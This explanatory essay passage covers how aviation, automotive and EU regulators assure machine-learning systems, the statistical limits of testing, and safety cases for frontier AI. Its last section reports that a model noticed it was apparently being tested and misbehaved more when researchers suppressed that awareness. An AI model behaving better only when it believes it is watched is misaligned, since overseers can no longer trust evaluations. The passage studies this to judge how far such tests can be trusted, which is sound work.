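Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this method doesn't work for neural networks. They work for aerospace companies that want to use such networks. One problem is that every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. By this measure, running the Dallas prompt once could fully cover a language model, although it would reveal almost nothing about how the model handles Australian capitals.

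Traceability fails too, because although developers can state what they want the whole network to do, nobody wrote its weights to fulfil particular requirements, and people can't tell what a weight is for by reading it. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International described these difficulties in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional methods could not provide enough confidence by themselves.

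Interpretability could restore part of the missing traceability. But a circuit like the one Lindsey and colleagues found for the Dallas prompt provides it in only one direction, from a behavior to the components involved in it. An engineer would also want to know that no part of the network does an unwanted job, and for that she would have to account for every component, including those outside the circuit.

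### What aviation authorities accept instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which concentrates on how a network learned and how well it performs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must show that their data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, and must test the trained model on independent data. They must also quantify how well it will perform on new inputs (a generalisation bound) and check that it remains stable when an input changes slightly. Finally, they must show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer has not made its performance worse.

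Most of the evidence these standards accept is statistical, backed by careful records. A generalisation bound, such as Hoeffding's, is reliable only to the extent that the data match flight conditions, and nobody can check that match by inspecting the network. EASA is also exploring formal proofs about networks as another kind of evidence.

EASA's guidance requires two kinds of explanation. Developers and certifiers need enough technical insight to trace and justify the model's behaviour, while pilots and controllers need to understand its outputs well enough to use them. Heatmaps that show which parts of an image mattered are one accepted technique. Where full insight into the model's logic isn't possible, EASA expects developers to add other safety measures. An explanation therefore counts as support for the test results, and approval doesn't require a complete account of the mechanism.

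The guidance is still changing. EASA published the second version in March 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of the third version, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The draft's safeguards concern performance, data quality and the development process. The presentation gives the difficulty of understanding a network's design as a reason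 for a new standard, not as something developers must overcome before approval. A deployed model still counts as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development.

Both bodies limit what a learned system may do. EASA will not initially accept one at Level A or B, and the draft standard covers systems only up to Level C. Both also require that the model be trained on labelled examples before deployment and not learn in flight.

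The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. One of the first was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a Level D function, where an error would have minor consequences and the pilot makes the decision. The company submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Engineers could compare the network's answers with those of the slower conventional algorithm it replaced, but no such algorithm exists for the questions people ask a language model.

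In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. By this principle, a language model that writes Lean proofs could go without approval, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The detector would need approval, because the person at the screen has no atlas to check its output against.

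### Cars and the AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in 2024. It requires manufacturers to build an assurance argument that explains why the risk from errors in the AI component is acceptably low. They support the argument with evidence about the training data, the design, the test results and the vehicle's behaviour on the road. Explanations of how a network works can contribute to this argument, but the specification does not treat them as a substitute for the other evidence.

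Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much more general. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the measure they used, in its instructions. This requires statistical evidence, but the Article sets no minimum accuracy, and a declared accuracy can mislead if the measure is poor. Article 15 does not mention explanations, though Article 13 requires enough transparency for the people who deploy a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

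These documents accept a measured error rate, along with reasons to think the measurement applies to actual use, and none requires proof that the system's outputs are correct. It therefore matters how low an error rate anyone can measure.

### How far testing can go

Suppose that researchers test the detector on n false answers and it catches all of them. Let p be its true rate of marking false answers as "true". If the answers are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

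(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the detector catches all 1,000 false answers in a test, the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it passes no more than about 0.3 per cent of false answers, but not that it passes none.

At a base rate of 90 per cent, a "true" reading from the detector is wrong about once in 180 times. Suppose that the operator wants it to be wrong only once in a million times. If the detector still passes 99 per cent of true answers (0.891 of all answers), its error rate on false ones must satisfy

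0.1p / (0.891 + 0.1p) = 10⁻⁶, which gives p ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁶.

Setting 3/n equal to this figure gives an n of about 340,000, so the researchers would need to check that many false answers without misreading any as true. If they took answers as the model produced them, they would have to go through about 3.4 million to find that many false ones. A single misreading would raise the requirement to about 530,000 false answers, because the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n.

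Errors in the labels would be an even bigger obstacle. If just one in 10,000 answers labelled "false" were really true, the set would contain 34 true answers. The detector would correctly mark nearly all of them "true", but the test would count these as more than 30 failures. The labels therefore have to be more accurate than the detector is meant to be. Obeso and colleagues' automatic labels were far less accurate than that.

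Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied the same reasoning to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators want catastrophic failures on an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340 years with a thousand machines running continuously. They also considered running several separately written programs and taking a vote. This helps greatly if the programs fail independently, but they argued that nobody can assume independence, and that confirming it at such low failure rates would also take far too much testing.

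Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that someone begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate (formally, a flat prior) and sees it run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another s hours is then

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Near certainty requires either testing for much longer than the period of interest or starting with strong grounds for confidence from sources other than testing. Knowledge of a network's mechanism could in principle provide such grounds. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other evidence available to engineers at the time, including evidence about how a program was developed, could justify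 claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

These results help explain why DO-178C relies on readable code and not on a measured failure rate. They also suggest why Level C is a sensible limit for learned systems, although the committee's own reason for the limit is that the technology is new. For failures of Level C severity, the usual target for an airliner is less than one in 100,000 flight hours. To show that a system meets this target, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred machines could complete in about four months. Above Level C, testing can't provide enough evidence, and nobody has a substitute for reading the code.

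### Safety cases

When no single kind of evidence is enough, engineers often combine several in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Under this approach, a regulator sets goals and operators show how they will meet them, which suits industries that change faster than detailed rules can.

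A safety case for the reference service might claim that the detector rarely passes false answers, that users' questions resemble the ones in its tests, and that somebody will update the service if a state moves its capital. Test results would support the first claim, and records of users' questions would support the second. The third depends on a staff member checking the news for such changes. Evidence from inside the model is not enough in the Houston case, but a safety case can address it because it covers the whole service.

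Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that a good safety case can provide knowledge, not just a reasonable belief, that a system is safe. One example is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. People first make a value judgement about how safe the system must be. Whether it meets that threshold is then a factual question. On their account, someone who believes the system meets the threshold knows it if the belief is true and came from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the test results.

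This knowledge is fallible, because the reasoning in a safety case is informal and later evidence can undermine it. The ventilator system might be safe with trained staff in one hospital and unsafe in another. Kaas and Habli add that no one can know infallibly that an AI system is safe, because developers' intentions do not fully determine what a network learns, its workings are opaque, and people may use the same system in many settings with far-reaching effects. Formal proofs about a network would not make this knowledge infallible, since they do not cover the sensors and people around it.

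Their argument has a gap, though. If a safety case supports a false claim, its readers only think they have fallible knowledge of safety. Whether a safety case gives knowledge on this account therefore depends on how often accepted safety cases turn out to be right, and there is little evidence on this. Habli and colleagues report the criticism that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and acknowledge that people adopt them because they seem sensible. They also mention the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which showed how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

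Chen (2025), in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a memorandum for NASA, instead describes safety regulations as giving regulators and manufacturers a common basis for deciding when they know that a system is safe. Chen argues that what counts as knowing depends on which possible failures the speaker has to rule out, and an engineer has to rule out more than a buyer does. A careful buyer who says he knows that his new car is safe and an engineer who designed part of its safety system and says that neither of them knows this can therefore both be right.

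This gives a practical answer to who decides which possibilities are near enough to matter. It makes disagreements easier to settle, but the list of possibilities can still be incomplete. For example, if the developers of the Covid classifiers had agreed to test only on unseen X-rays from the same collection, every classifier would have passed.

### Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the ability to help attackers enough. This fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a reader would need a confidence in each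 component of about

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer and does not require the components to be independent. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent come to about 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, an argument with fifty components would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3 per cent would be very hard to achieve for claims about what attackers will do.

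Several different arguments for the same claim might support it better than one does. As with two tests of the same answer, this works only to the extent that the arguments do not share a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the confidence figures from several language models, which would act as the experts in the Delphi method, a structured way of combining experts' estimates. Other people could then repeat the exercise and read the reasoning behind each number. That would make the figures easier to check, but it wouldn't make them accurate, since models that learned from similar text may well make the same errors. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, and thought the attempt was useful mainly because it exposes weak points in the argument.

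Specialists in older safety-critical industries have more basic objections. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that alignment researchers' attempts to borrow from safety assurance have significant limitations, and they rework an existing sketch of a safety case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. Habli and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier models usually cover a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. In aviation or medicine, a safety claim always refers to a specific setting. This is a serious problem for interpretability evidence, which also covers the model but not the people and equipment around it.

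Interpretability evidence already appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, such as Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model did well in behavioural tests of alignment, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations related to this awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, though still no more than other recent models did.

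This version of the experiment could reveal a policy hidden from behavioural tests. The increase in misbehaviour showed that the original scores had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. The increase was modest, which was some reassurance, but the researchers could not be sure that they had suppressed every representation that mattered. The interpretability evidence therefore helped them judge how far to trust the behavioural tests, but did not replace those tests. Anthropic had to decide for itself how much weight to give the evidence because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C to specify how much evidence is enough.
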